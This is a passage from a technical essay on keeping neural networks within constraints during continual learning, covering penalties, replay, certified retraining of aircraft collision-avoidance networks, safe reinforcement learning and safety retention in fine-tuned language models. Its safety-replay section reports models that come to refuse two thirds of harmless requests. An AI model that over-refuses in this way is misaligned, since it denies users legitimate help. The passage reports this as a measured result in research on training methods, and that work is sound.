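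This result is stronger than the one Mitchell and colleagues argue for, which is that a nearby model will probably violate the constraint. In the circle example, the invalid point is the exact minimum of the loss, so better training only brings the output closer to it. For $k=1$, the best valid compromise is the point halfway round the arc, at $(0.71, 0.71)$. But the loss is lower at $(0.5, 0.5)$, and it has no term that favours points on the circle.

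Replay produces the same blend under squared error. If the buffer holds the old example and training gives it a weight of $1-\alpha$ and the new one a weight of $\alpha$, then $k = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Every training example is valid, but the model's output is an average of two valid points, which lies inside the circle rather than on it.

Whether a blend of two valid targets is also valid depends on the shape of the valid set. If the set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, the blend is always valid. The friction limits in the grasping problem are convex, so a blend of two permitted sets of forces is also permitted. Obstacles can make the valid set non-convex. If one demonstration passes to the left of a post and another to the right, the path halfway between them may go straight through it.

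### Task labels and heavier penalties

One objection is that the circle example gives the same input two targets. If the input included a task label, the network could output $(1,0)$ for the old task and $(0,1)$ for the new one, and the two losses would no longer conflict.

Labelling the tasks removes the blend. But the two tasks still share parameters, so training on the new label can move the output for the old one, and nothing keeps that output on the circle. Labels are also not always available. Mitchell and colleagues describe a robot that pushes a closed box and must work out the box's centre of mass from how it moves. The centre of mass can be anywhere in a continuous range, so there is no list of tasks to label.

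A more thorough version of the idea gives each task its own part of the network. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) point out in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* that completely separate sub-networks don't forget at all. But the system then has to pick the right sub-network, and what it learns on one task can no longer help with the others.

The other objection is that $k$ only has to be large enough to keep the violation within a tolerance. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 metre and the tolerance is 1 millimetre. The violation is roughly $1/(1+k)$ metres, so $k$ has to be about 1,000. With that $k$, the output moves only 1.4 millimetres towards a target 1.41 metres away, so the penalty meets the tolerance by preventing almost all of the learning. A large $k$ also requires small training steps, because gradient descent in this example diverges if the step size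 is above $1/(1+k)$.

A large $k$ does much less harm when the old and new targets are close together, or when the model can satisfy both. So the objection is reasonable for small refinements of a skill, but not for a new task that requires a substantially different output.

### Capping the old loss instead of penalising it

Since a fixed penalty can be too weak for one task and too strong for another, a natural improvement is to state how much forgetting is acceptable and let the training procedure find the weight. Elenter, Javidi and colleagues (2023), in *Primal Dual Continual Learning*, do this by minimising the new loss subject to a cap on the average loss of each old task $k$:

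$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] \le \epsilon_k$$

Each cap has a weight $\lambda_k$, called a dual variable. Training alternates between improving the parameters and updating the weights:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(\text{average loss on task } k - \epsilon_k)\big)$$

The weight grows while an old task is over its cap and falls once the task is under it. Unlike a fixed penalty, it can rise to match a stronger pull from the new loss. In tests on images, speech commands and medical scans, the method achieved comparatively high accuracy and low forgetting at most buffer sizes, although in some settings no method did much better than plain replay.

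But a cap on an average permits large individual errors. Suppose the old task has 1,000 points on the sphere and the cap on the mean squared error is 1 square millimetre. The hand can be exactly right at 999 points and about 32 millimetres off the surface at the last one, because $32^2$ divided by 1,000 is about 1. If an obstacle is 1 centimetre from the surface, the hand may hit it even though the model has met the cap.

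Elenter and colleagues also propose a stricter version with a separate cap for every stored example. If a stored target is valid and the output's squared error against it is at most $\epsilon$, the output is within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of a valid point. This bounds the violation, but only for examples in the buffer.

The stricter version does not put the output on the circle either. With a cap of 0.01 on the squared distance to the old target, the best output lies 0.1 away from $(1,0)$ on the straight line towards $(0,1)$. The dual variable settles at about 13, so it acts as another value of $k$, and the output has a length of 0.93. If the model cannot meet the cap, the dual variable can grow without limit while the model continues to exceed it.

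### How drift accumulates over many updates

The effect of a penalty depends on which earlier version of the model it compares the new one with. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) describes both parameter penalties and distillation as using the model from the end of the previous task. After twenty tasks, the penalty for the twenty-first holds the model near version twenty, which may already be some way from version one.

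If each task moves the hand by at most 1 millimetre, twenty tasks can move it by up to 20 millimetres. The total may well be smaller, because shifts in random directions partly cancel, and twenty independent shifts of 1 millimetre typically add up to about 4.5 millimetres. But the circle example shows that we can't count on cancellation, because blending two points on a circle always moves the output inwards.

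Suppose the target for one input alternates between $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the output starts at $(1,0)$, $k=9$, and the penalty is always tied to the latest output. Each update then keeps nine tenths of the old output and adds a tenth of the target. No update moves the output by more than about 0.14, but the violation grows from 0.09 after the first update to 0.28 after the twentieth. A much weaker penalty, with $k=1$, would have allowed about the same violation in one step.

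Tying the penalty to the original output prevents this. In the same example, the violation would never exceed 0.09. Replay has the same advantage for the inputs in its buffer if their stored targets are the original ones. EWC can also keep a separate penalty for every past task, but then both the storage and the total penalty grow with the number of tasks, and the larger penalty makes each new task harder to learn.

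### What happens during an update

The claims so far concern the model at the end of each task. De Lange and colleagues measured accuracy after every training step. They split a set of photographs in 100 categories into 20 tasks and trained a network on them with replay. At the end of training, the network's average accuracy over all tasks was 32.9%. But its lowest accuracy on each earlier task after learning it averaged only 0.5%. The network had almost completely lost these tasks at some point and then partly recovered them.

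They call this temporary forgetting the stability gap. The gap is larger when the tasks differ more. In a test with three sets of rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, but it lowered the average minimum accuracy by 25 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%. Models trained with EWC, Synaptic Intelligence or distillation also showed the gap, even when each task had its own output layer.

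At the first step of a new task, the parameters equal their old values, so the EWC penalty and its gradient are both zero. The same is true of distillation, because the old and new outputs are identical. With replay, the network has usually just finished fitting the old examples, so the gradient of their loss is close to zero. The first steps therefore follow the new task almost entirely, and the three methods begin to constrain the model only after it has changed.

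A better approximation to the old loss doesn't prevent this. Hess and colleagues gave networks all of the old data at every step, and accuracy still dropped at the start of new tasks. On one sequence of photographs, the average lowest accuracy was 22.5%, against a final average of 32.2%. They also tried removing the part of each step that would raise the old loss. With ordinary replay, this raised the average lowest accuracy from 83.1% to 84.1% on rotated digits, but lowered it from 12.4% to zero on the same sequence of photographs. However, they found no clear gap when the networks saw each new photograph only once.

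Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same effect in control, using reinforcement learning, in which a model called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their agents had to balance a pole in three tasks that differed only in how the measurements of the pole and cart were scrambled. The agents always knew which task they faced and continued to train on all earlier ones. Across 50 runs of each of four algorithms, performance on old tasks still dropped sharply after at least one change of task, then partly or fully recovered. This result bears directly on the objection about task labels, because these agents had them.

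Pusch and colleagues also tested models on the straight line between the parameters at the end of one task and those at the end of the next. For two of the four algorithms, these models performed nearly as well on the first task as the two endpoints, even though training had passed through much worse models. So for those two, there was a path between the endpoints that avoided the large drop in performance. For the other two, performance also dropped markedly along the straight line.

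Other work suggests that the gap is widespread but may be reducible. *Chunking* (2023) found it even when successive portions of data came from the same distribution, so it can occur without a change of task. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) notes that researchers have also seen it in large language models, and proposes a different update rule that reduces it.

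Drift during an update matters only if the intermediate versions of the model are used. A robot that learns while it works acts on them, but a company that trains a copy and deploys it only after testing never relies on them. Most of these experiments measured accuracy, and a classifier in the middle of a stability gap still outputs a category from the list, even if it is the wrong one. The results show that drift during an update can be far larger than the drift between its start and end, but they don't measure how often a constrained output would become invalid.

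### Speed limits and a coffee mug

The experiments in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) come closest to testing validity itself. They used three simulated robots. A two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" had to run as far as possible without exceeding a speed limit, while losing and regaining legs every million time steps. A robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence, without tipping a coffee mug in the way.

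Each robot had a cost as well as a reward. For the runners, the cost was 1 for every step above the speed limit, and for the arm it was the tilt of the mug in degrees. Coursey and colleagues compared eight algorithms, with five runs of each. Five of them show the pattern:

- PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores the cost.
- PPO+EWC adds the usual EWC penalty.
- CPO limits the expected cost but has no protection against forgetting.
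- Safe EWC is PPO+EWC with five times the cost subtracted from the reward.
- Cost-Fisher EWC is PPO+EWC with changed importance weights, so that actions with a high cost count for less.

| Method | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Ant: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.242 | 7,368 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO+EWC | 0.242 | 6,423 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
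| CPO | 0.588 | 496 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 | 393 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 0.221 | 6,294 | 11,209 | 79% | 126,259 |

Forgetting is the drop in reward when a robot returns to an earlier task, as a share of the range of rewards. The costs vary widely between runs, especially for the arm, so the small differences between PPO and PPO+EWC mean little. For the two runners, though, adding EWC to PPO clearly left the cost far above that of CPO or Safe EWC.

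PPO+EWC never learned the speed limit, so this result doesn't show that EWC forgot it. It does show that protecting old behaviour is no substitute for training on the constraint. Safe EWC, which was trained on the constraint, had the lowest costs on both runners but completed only 14% of the tasks on the arm.

Cost-Fisher EWC is the most direct attempt to make the penalty protect safe behaviour. It divides each past action's contribution to the Fisher information by one plus the action's cost. On the runners this is a mild change, because a step's cost is either 0 or 1, so an unsafe step still counts half as much as a safe one. On the arm, an action that leaves the mug lying flat counts only 1/91 as much as a safe one, yet the total cost was about the same as with ordinary EWC.

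Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. On the cheetah, the cost rose from 393 to 6,423, and they suggest the new term was too weak compared with the reward and the EWC penalty. But all the reported figures are identical to those for PPO+EWC, which has no cost term, so the addition may have had no effect. One possible reason is that the simulator records the cost as a plain number, which has no gradient with respect to the policy's parameters.

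The clearest sign of lost safety appeared when the task changed. Every method whose violations were plotted over time broke the limits more often just after a change, although the limits stayed the same. On the arm, CPO's violations jumped when the task switched from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned later.

Part of the reason may be that the set of safe actions can change while the speed limit stays the same. When the cheetah loses a leg, the same torque on its joints produces a different speed. Bounding violation by drift assumes that the old output is still valid for the current input, which may not be true after such a change. Keeping the new actions close to the old ones could then prolong the violations.

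The survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes a more favourable result. A method by Josifovski and co-workers, which combines safe reinforcement learning with a penalty on changes to important parameters, reduced forgetting and controlled the average cost in tests on a robot. But *SafeAdapt* (2026) reports that agents in simple grid worlds can lose previously learned safe behaviour with EWC alone.

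Coursey and colleagues studied only soft constraints, which limit the expected cost and so allow occasional violations, as a cap on the average loss does. They leave open how to handle constraints that a robot must never violate, such as those on a rocket engine.

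## Replayed examples and the constraints they leave out

Replay holds a model to good answers on the inputs in its buffer. A constraint, however, usually applies to every input of a certain kind, including inputs that nobody stored. Write $R$ for the region of inputs it applies to and $N(x)$ for the network's output. The constraint is then

$$N(x) \in V(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in R$$

while a buffer is a finite list of points, and few or none of them may lie in $R$.

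### An aircraft straight ahead

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its lookup table takes more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to do the same job in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" (no need to turn) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

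Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out ten properties to check in these networks. Under property 3, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The region is a box in the five inputs:

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

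Here $\rho$ is the distance in feet, $\theta$ the direction and $\psi$ the relative heading in radians, and the speeds are in feet per second. At those speeds the aircraft are less than a second from meeting.

The box spans about 0.5% of the possible distances, 1.9% of the directions, 0.7% of the headings and 20% of each range of speeds. Multiplying these gives about one part in 40 million of the whole input range. A buffer of a million inputs drawn evenly from that range would have roughly a 1 in 40 chance of containing any from the box. Real training data isn't spread evenly, so the true share of inputs in the box could be very different. But Pham and Sun (2024) also say in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* that old training data rarely falls in the regions their properties cover, which they give as the reason ordinary replay often failed to preserve those properties.

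Storing points inside the box would help but leave gaps between them. As Katz and colleagues note, even 1.5 million simulated encounters can't prove that a network has no faults. Stored points can cover a region only if the network's output can't change much between them. Suppose that at a stored point some other advisory beats "clear of conflict" by $m$, and that this lead changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Property 3 then holds everywhere within $m/L$ of the point, so a fine enough grid of such points would cover the box. A grid with ten values for each of five inputs has 100,000 points, which is feasible. For a small image with 784 pixels, the same grid has $10^{784}$ points. Further training can also raise $L$, which would open new gaps.

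A verifier avoids the gaps by checking the whole region at once. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, took just under eight hours in total to prove property 3 for all 42 networks the property applies to. It timed out on property 7, which covers one network's entire input range.

### Certified continual learning

Retraining voids such a proof, because the proof concerns the old parameters. Pham and Sun therefore keep it in a form that can guide the retraining. Their certificate lists a range for every neuron in every layer. If the input lies in the box, the neurons of the next layer must lie in their ranges, which forces the layer after that into its ranges, and so on to the output. With $\phi^l$ for the ranges at layer $l$, $f^l$ for the computation that follows and $\xi$ for the property, the certificate has to satisfy

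$$\phi^l \text{ and } x^{l+1} = f^l(x^l)\ \Rightarrow\ \phi^{l+1} \ \text{ for every } l, \qquad \phi^k \Rightarrow \xi$$

For one aircraft network, the score for "clear of conflict" lies between −3.35 and 1.75 throughout the input box, and the score for the third advisory lies between 2.04 and 2.39. The network chooses the advisory with the highest score, so it never chooses "clear of conflict" in the box. The ranges may include values that never occur, so a retrained network can leave its old ranges and still never choose "clear of conflict" there.

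Before retraining, Pham and Sun draw a few random inputs from each property's region, label them with the old network's answers and add them to the new data. They used five inputs for the aircraft property and ten per property elsewhere, because many artificial inputs could distort the training. This method replays a constraint without using any of the original data. Copying the old network's answers is safe here because the certificate covers the whole region.

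Retraining also penalises any neuron that leaves its range. For a neuron with value $v$ and range $[a, b]$, the penalty is zero inside the range and $(v - \tfrac{a+b}{2})^2$ outside it. The penalty applies only to training inputs in the property's region, so without the sampled inputs it would often have no inputs to apply to. If the network has gained neurons for the new task, a second penalty discourages changes to the old ones.

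The samples and the penalties make the property more likely to survive, but only the checks that follow guarantee that it does. The method first runs a quick test of whether each layer still satisfies the certificate. If any layer doesn't, the verifier tries to prove the property again from scratch, and it produces a new certificate if it succeeds.

If that fails too, the method adjusts the network directly, a step called clipping. A neuron's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer plus a constant, the bias $\beta$. The certificate's ranges for the previous layer give a smallest and a largest possible weighted sum, $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$. The neuron then stays within $[a, b]$ exactly when

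$$a - s_{\min} \ \le\ \beta\ \le\ b - s_{\max}$$

and clipping sets $\beta$ to the middle of this interval. No suitable bias exists if the weighted sum can vary by more than the width of the range.

This happened at all five outputs of one aircraft network. To remedy it, Pham and Sun widened two of the output ranges in directions that do not endanger property 3. They lowered the bottom limit for "clear of conflict" from −3.35 to −6.70 and raised the top limit for the third advisory from 2.39 to 4.77. Suitable biases then existed for both outputs, and the property held again. Accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%.

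The soundness theorem guarantees that every certificate remaining after clipping is valid. The algorithm drops certificates it can't restore, so in principle a network could finish with none. An operator can see which properties are certain to hold and decline to deploy a network that has lost a certificate.

### Which properties survived

For the aircraft networks, the new data described a distant aircraft, where the right advice is "clear of conflict", which property 3 rules out. The image networks learned five categories and then the other five. Their properties required local robustness, meaning that the label of one specific image must not change if every pixel changes by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for CIFAR10. A fourth network predicted incomes from census data, and its prediction for each of ten people had to be the same regardless of their gender.

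The table gives the number of properties that survived retraining, with the accuracy afterwards in brackets.

| Training data and method | Aircraft (of 42) | MNIST (of 25) | CIFAR10 (of 25) | Census (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 37 (89.3%) | 0 (46.9%) | 0 (37.0%) | 10 (81.9%) |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 42 (90.8%) | 23 (93.0%) | 4 (46.8%) | 10 (84.1%) |
| Samples from the properties' regions | 41 (89.5%) | 25 (75.3%) | 25 (29.6%) | 10 (83.5%) |
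| Full method | 42 (89.4%) | 25 (74.7%) | 25 (33.0%) | 10 (82.6%) |
| Full method with 20% replay | 42 (90.7%) | 25 (93.2%) | 25 (39.8%) | 10 (84.1%) |

The contrast is sharpest on CIFAR10, where 250 sampled inputs preserved all 25 properties, while about 5,000 replayed images preserved four. Yet replay produced a much more accurate classifier (46.8% against 29.6%). Combining replay with the full method did not lower accuracy on the digits, but lowered it by 7 percentage points on CIFAR10.

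On the aircraft networks, ordinary replay did slightly better than the five samples. Old data can evidently preserve a property even when it wasn't chosen to do so, presumably by keeping the network's behaviour stable more generally. But a verifier was needed to tell the 42 successes from the 37.

Only one of the 45 networks in these tests needed clipping. Almost all the properties survived because of steps that don't guarantee they will, and the verifier then confirmed that they held. The experiments are therefore good evidence for sampling from a constraint's region, but they show very little about how well clipping works.

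In the CIFAR10 comparison, ordinary forgetting may explain many of the 21 losses for the network trained with replay. A robustness property fails if the image itself gets a new label, and this network misclassified more than half of the test images. The true number of losses may also be smaller, because the verifier can fail to prove a property that holds. The sampled inputs were near-copies of the same 25 images that the test used. That is fair if those 25 properties are what matters, but it provides little evidence about robustness around any other image.

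### All the certificates and none of the middle digits

Pham and Sun also trained a network to recognise the digits 0 and 1, then retrained it four times, each time on the next two digits, up to 8 and 9. All 25 robustness properties concerned images of 0 and 1. With the full method and no old data, all 25 still held after every round, but overall accuracy fell to 34.2%. The final network recognised 64.4% of the 0s, 78.1% of the 1s, 0.0% of the digits from 2 to 7, and more than 95% of the 8s and 9s.

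Nothing in the training had protected those six digits, because they had no properties of their own and their images were gone by the last round. Pham and Sun reply that in practice new data may bring new properties, which would protect more of the digits. Adding 20% of the old data also fixed most of the problem. Accuracy was then between 74.8% and 97.9% on every digit, and all 25 properties were intact.

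Replay alone reached 90.1% on the digits, but the number of properties that held went from 25 to 22, then 24, 24 and 25. On CIFAR10, the number went from 25 to 18, then 15, 17 and 8.

A model can also satisfy a constraint because it has learned little. In the speed-limit experiments of Coursey and colleagues, the cheetah trained with experience replay had a cost of 667, less than a tenth of the cost under plain training, but its reward was also much lower, at 505 compared with 2,079. Coursey and colleagues attribute much of the low cost to slow learning. A robot that barely runs will seldom exceed a speed limit.

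Certified continual learning has so far worked on small networks. The largest in the main comparison had 4,582 neurons, and Pham and Sun expect verification to limit the size of network they can handle. Half of the properties they tested concerned tiny boxes around single images. The method also needs someone to specify each region in advance, in a form that a computer can sample from and a verifier can process. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) also needs a stated property, but it certifies a region of parameters and can use a replay buffer while doing so.

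### Constraints that nobody can write as a box

No set of inequalities defines which requests to a language model are harmful. Developers have example requests and classifiers that judge the answers, so they can sample harmful requests but cannot prove anything about all of them. Recent work on language models therefore develops ways to sample these requests, without a proof that covers every one.

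A model that is fine-tuned repeatedly needs some protection, such as replay. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), plain fine-tuning on three specialised fields in turn lowered a Llama-2 model's safety score from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5 and then 43.6. With the paper's own method the score was 85.2, but that method combines replay with other protections, so the result doesn't show how much replay contributed.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several continual learning methods on this problem. Dark Experience Replay worked best. It stores harmful requests together with the raw scores that the old model gave to each possible next word, and trains the new model to reproduce those scores. This is functional regularisation with anchor points chosen from the inputs where safety matters. The old model in these experiments had just been through safety training, so its outputs were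 worth preserving.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, study a case where the old model is less reliable. They fine-tuned two small, older models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. The buffer held 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. They used the same buffer to match the old model's scores, to train on the stored answers, or to do both. The table gives averages over three task orders. "Harmful" is the share of harmful test requests that the model complied with, and "refused" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking test requests that it refused.

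| Training | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: refused | Llama: harmful | Llama: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Matching old scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching the old scores kept both models close to their original behaviour, so Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests. The buffer contained only requests that the old model had handled properly, but staying close to the old model on those 500 requests also preserved its behaviour on others, including its mistakes.

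Training on the stored answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Refusing everything would satisfy a ban on harmful answers, just as zero force satisfied the friction limits. The scores on the new tasks did not reveal the problem, since Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method.

The mix of examples in the replay buffer affects which requests the model refuses. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado made the buffer half harmful and half harmless requests, refusals of harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, and compliance with harmful requests rose by 1 to 6 points. They tested this on only two task orders with one model, so the best mix is still unknown.

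### Choosing what to replay

When the buffer is small, it matters which parts of the region the examples come from. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, added safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and scored the resulting model's harmfulness from 0 to 4. The score was 2.37 without safety examples, 1.48 with 150 chosen at random, 1.32 with 150 spread evenly over categories of harm, and 1.19 with 150 spread evenly and limited to clear refusals. With 1,000 examples the choice hardly mattered, with scores of 0.57 for random selection and 0.53 for an even spread, as one would expect if a large random sample reaches most categories anyway.

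The answers attached to the examples matter more. Companies rarely publish their safety training data, so Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had each model generate requests in chosen areas of harm and then answer them. A separate classifier flagged the unsafe answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, an average of 6.28% of Llama 3's responses were harmful. Mixing in the generated examples, as 10% of the training data, lowered this to 5.91% when the answers were left unchanged, to 4.99% when the unsafe ones were dropped, and to 0.58% when safe answers replaced them. The requests that the old model had answered unsafely were the most useful to replay, provided the answers were corrected first. Mixing in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised the figure to 31.60%, which Fang and colleagues attribute to unverified, low-quality examples.

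More replay isn't always better. When generated examples made up 30% of the data instead of 10%, harmful responses on one benchmark rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues' theoretical bound on the loss of safety gets tighter as the share of replay grows, so it doesn't explain this increase. Their main measures, harmful responses and task accuracy, wouldn't detect a model that refuses too much.

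A buffer can also lose coverage over time. In reinforcement learning, buffers often hold only recent experience, so once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stops producing examples of it and the old ones eventually drop out. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) points out that the agent then stops avoiding the states that led to the catastrophe. The paper's remedy is to keep a separate, permanent store of dangerous states, from which a second model learns to predict danger and penalise it.

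*Self-ReSET* (2026) instead keeps updating the buffer with the model's current failures. While a language model reasons through a request, a guard model labels each position as safe or unsafe. Two unsafe labels in a row mark the reasoning as an error, and the faulty part goes into the buffer so that the model can practise recovering from it. This concentrates training on violations the model actually commits, but the buffer can't include violations that the guard fails to recognise or that the model hasn't yet produced.

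## Parse trees, tool calls and other outputs built from discrete parts

Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, but whether a piece of text parses is not. Language models often write text for other software to read, such as a tool call, which is a request that a program then executes. In an example from Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, a model has to give a city, a number of days and a temperature unit in JSON, a common format for structured data:

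`{"city": "Paris", "days": 3, "unit": "C"}`

If the model leaves out the closing bracket, the text differs from a valid call by one character out of about forty, but a strict program rejects all of it.

A sentence diagram can fail in a less visible way. A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head. In "The cat chased a mouse", the head of "the" is "cat", the head of "a" is "mouse", and the head of both "cat" and "mouse" is "chased", which is the root. The links must form a tree, so that following them from any word leads to the root. Suppose further training changes the head of "cat" to "the". The parser's choices for the other four words are still right, but "the" and "cat" are now each other's heads, so the links between them form a loop that never reaches "chased", and the result is not a tree.

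*Dependency Parsing as Head Selection* (2016) describes a parser that picks each word's head separately. Any word may be the head of any other, so no single choice shows that the output isn't a tree. Most of the parser's outputs were trees anyway, and for the others a search algorithm found the highest-scoring tree.

Such a search enforces only the rules its designers build in. A dependency tree may have only one root word, but ordinary tree search can return a tree with several, and *Please Mind the Root* (2020) reports violation rates as high as 24% for this rule. The repaired tree can also be wrong. In *On Multilingual Training of Neural Dependency Parsers* (2017), tree search often made the results slightly worse. The network was so confident in its first choices that its scores for the alternatives were only noise, so the search usually broke cycles in the wrong place.

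### Small errors at 200 positions

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an output has 200 positions, the model chooses a permissible token at each with probability $r$, and the errors are independent. One error makes the whole output invalid, so the chance of a valid output is $r^{200}$:

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82, \qquad 0.997^{200} \approx 0.55$$

If later training lowers the reliability at each position from 99.9% to 99.7%, the share of invalid outputs rises from 18% to 45%.

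The calculation simplifies real outputs, where almost any token is permissible inside a quoted string and errors tend to occur together. It also assumes that the model samples each token from its probabilities. If the model always takes the most probable token instead, it still chooses a permissible token that has 99.7% probability, and the change does no harm. Validity then depends on margins, as it did for the mushroom labels, but a near tie at just one of the 200 positions can be enough to make the output invalid.

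### What a small divergence guarantees

Marek and colleagues reason that if a model's outputs on prior data remain unchanged, its performance on overlapping tasks should too. This is plainly right when nothing changes. When the outputs change slightly, Pinsker's inequality limits the damage. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the old and new models' probabilities over whole outputs for the same input. Then

$$Q(\text{invalid}) - P(\text{invalid}) \ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

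where the divergence uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. This is the proper reply to the worry about missing brackets. A small enough KL divergence keeps the increase in invalid outputs small for any grammar, even one that the designer of the penalty knows nothing about.

However, the divergence has to cover the whole output. With independent positions, the divergences at each position add up:

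$$200\left(0.999 \ln\frac{0.999}{0.997} + 0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{0.003}\right) \approx 200 \times 0.0009 \approx 0.18$$

This assumes that training changed only the total probability of permissible tokens, because any other change would add to the divergence. The inequality then allows a rise of up to $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.30$, and the actual rise is 0.27. So the guarantee holds, but it permits almost all of the damage. The effect of the same change per token depends on the length of the output:

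| Positions | Valid before | Valid after | Rise in invalid outputs | Divergence (nats) | Pinsker bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 95.1% | 86.1% | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 81.9% | 54.8% | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 5.0% | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

A divergence of 0.0009 nats per token is nearly negligible for a ten-token answer. But the inequality guarantees a rise of at most one percentage point only if the divergence over the whole output is at most 0.0002 nats, which is a millionth of a nat per token for a 200-token output.

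The inequality also holds with the new model first. In the 200-position example, that order gives a divergence of 0.26 nats and a bound of 0.36. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) uses this order to monitor three small models as they learn three tasks in turn. It measures the divergence only at the first token of the reply. That suits tasks whose answer is a single letter, but it would miss a bracket that disappears 150 tokens later.

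### Updates that break correct parses

Research on structured outputs had already found that a better model can get inputs wrong that its predecessor got right. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, counted these failures in dependency parsing and in semantic parsing, which turns a request to a virtual assistant into a tree of intentions and details. Their negative flip rate is the percentage of all test cases where the old model was right and the new one is wrong. Dividing this rate by the new model's error rate gives the share of the new model's errors that the update introduced.

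Changing only the random seed when retraining a dependency parser caused 3.69% of all test sentences to go from completely right to wrong. Switching to another type of parser raised the share of completely correct sentences from 63.88% to 66.03%, but 3.73% of sentences got worse. In semantic parsing, moving to a larger model raised accuracy from 85.67% to 87.04%, yet almost a quarter of the new model's errors were on requests the old one had handled correctly.

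Cai and colleagues compared three remedies. For distillation, they trained the new parser on the old parser's outputs. The ensemble averaged the scores of five new parsers. In backward-congruent re-ranking, the new parser proposed ten outputs, and they kept the one the old parser scored highest. The table gives the negative flip rates for complete outputs.

| Update | No remedy | Distillation | Ensemble | Re-ranking |
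|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parser, new random seed | 3.69% | 3.82% | 2.51% | 1.12% |
| Dependency parser, new type | 3.73% | 3.62% | 2.83% | 1.20% |
| Semantic parser, more training data | 2.98% | 2.61% | 1.73% | 0.75% |
| Semantic parser, larger model | 3.16% | 1.97% | 2.70% | 0.69% |

Distillation did almost nothing for dependency parsing. Cai and colleagues suspect that the old parser was nearly perfect on its training sentences, so its outputs there barely differed from the correct answers. If so, the new parser learned little about how the old one behaved on unfamiliar sentences, and the problem would lie more with the sentences used for distillation than with distillation itself. Re-ranking worked best throughout and slightly improved accuracy, but it requires keeping both models in service.

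These figures measure lost correctness and don't show whether the outputs were structurally valid. One of the dependency parsers always searches for the best tree, so its new mistakes are valid trees with wrong links. The semantic parser writes its tree as text and could produce a malformed one, but the flip rate would count it the same as a well-formed wrong answer. Cai and colleagues also point out that this is not continual learning, because the old and new models perform the same task and the new one has access to all the earlier data.

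### Formats after further fine-tuning

Recent work on language models does measure changes in format. In *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B*, Saidzoda, Maxudov and colleagues (2026) took a small model that could already make tool calls in English and trained it on about 1.5 million Tajik web documents. Before training, 154 of its 174 outputs on English test requests contained the special tag that marks a tool call. After one pass, only one did, although 107 contained something like a JSON call without the tag.

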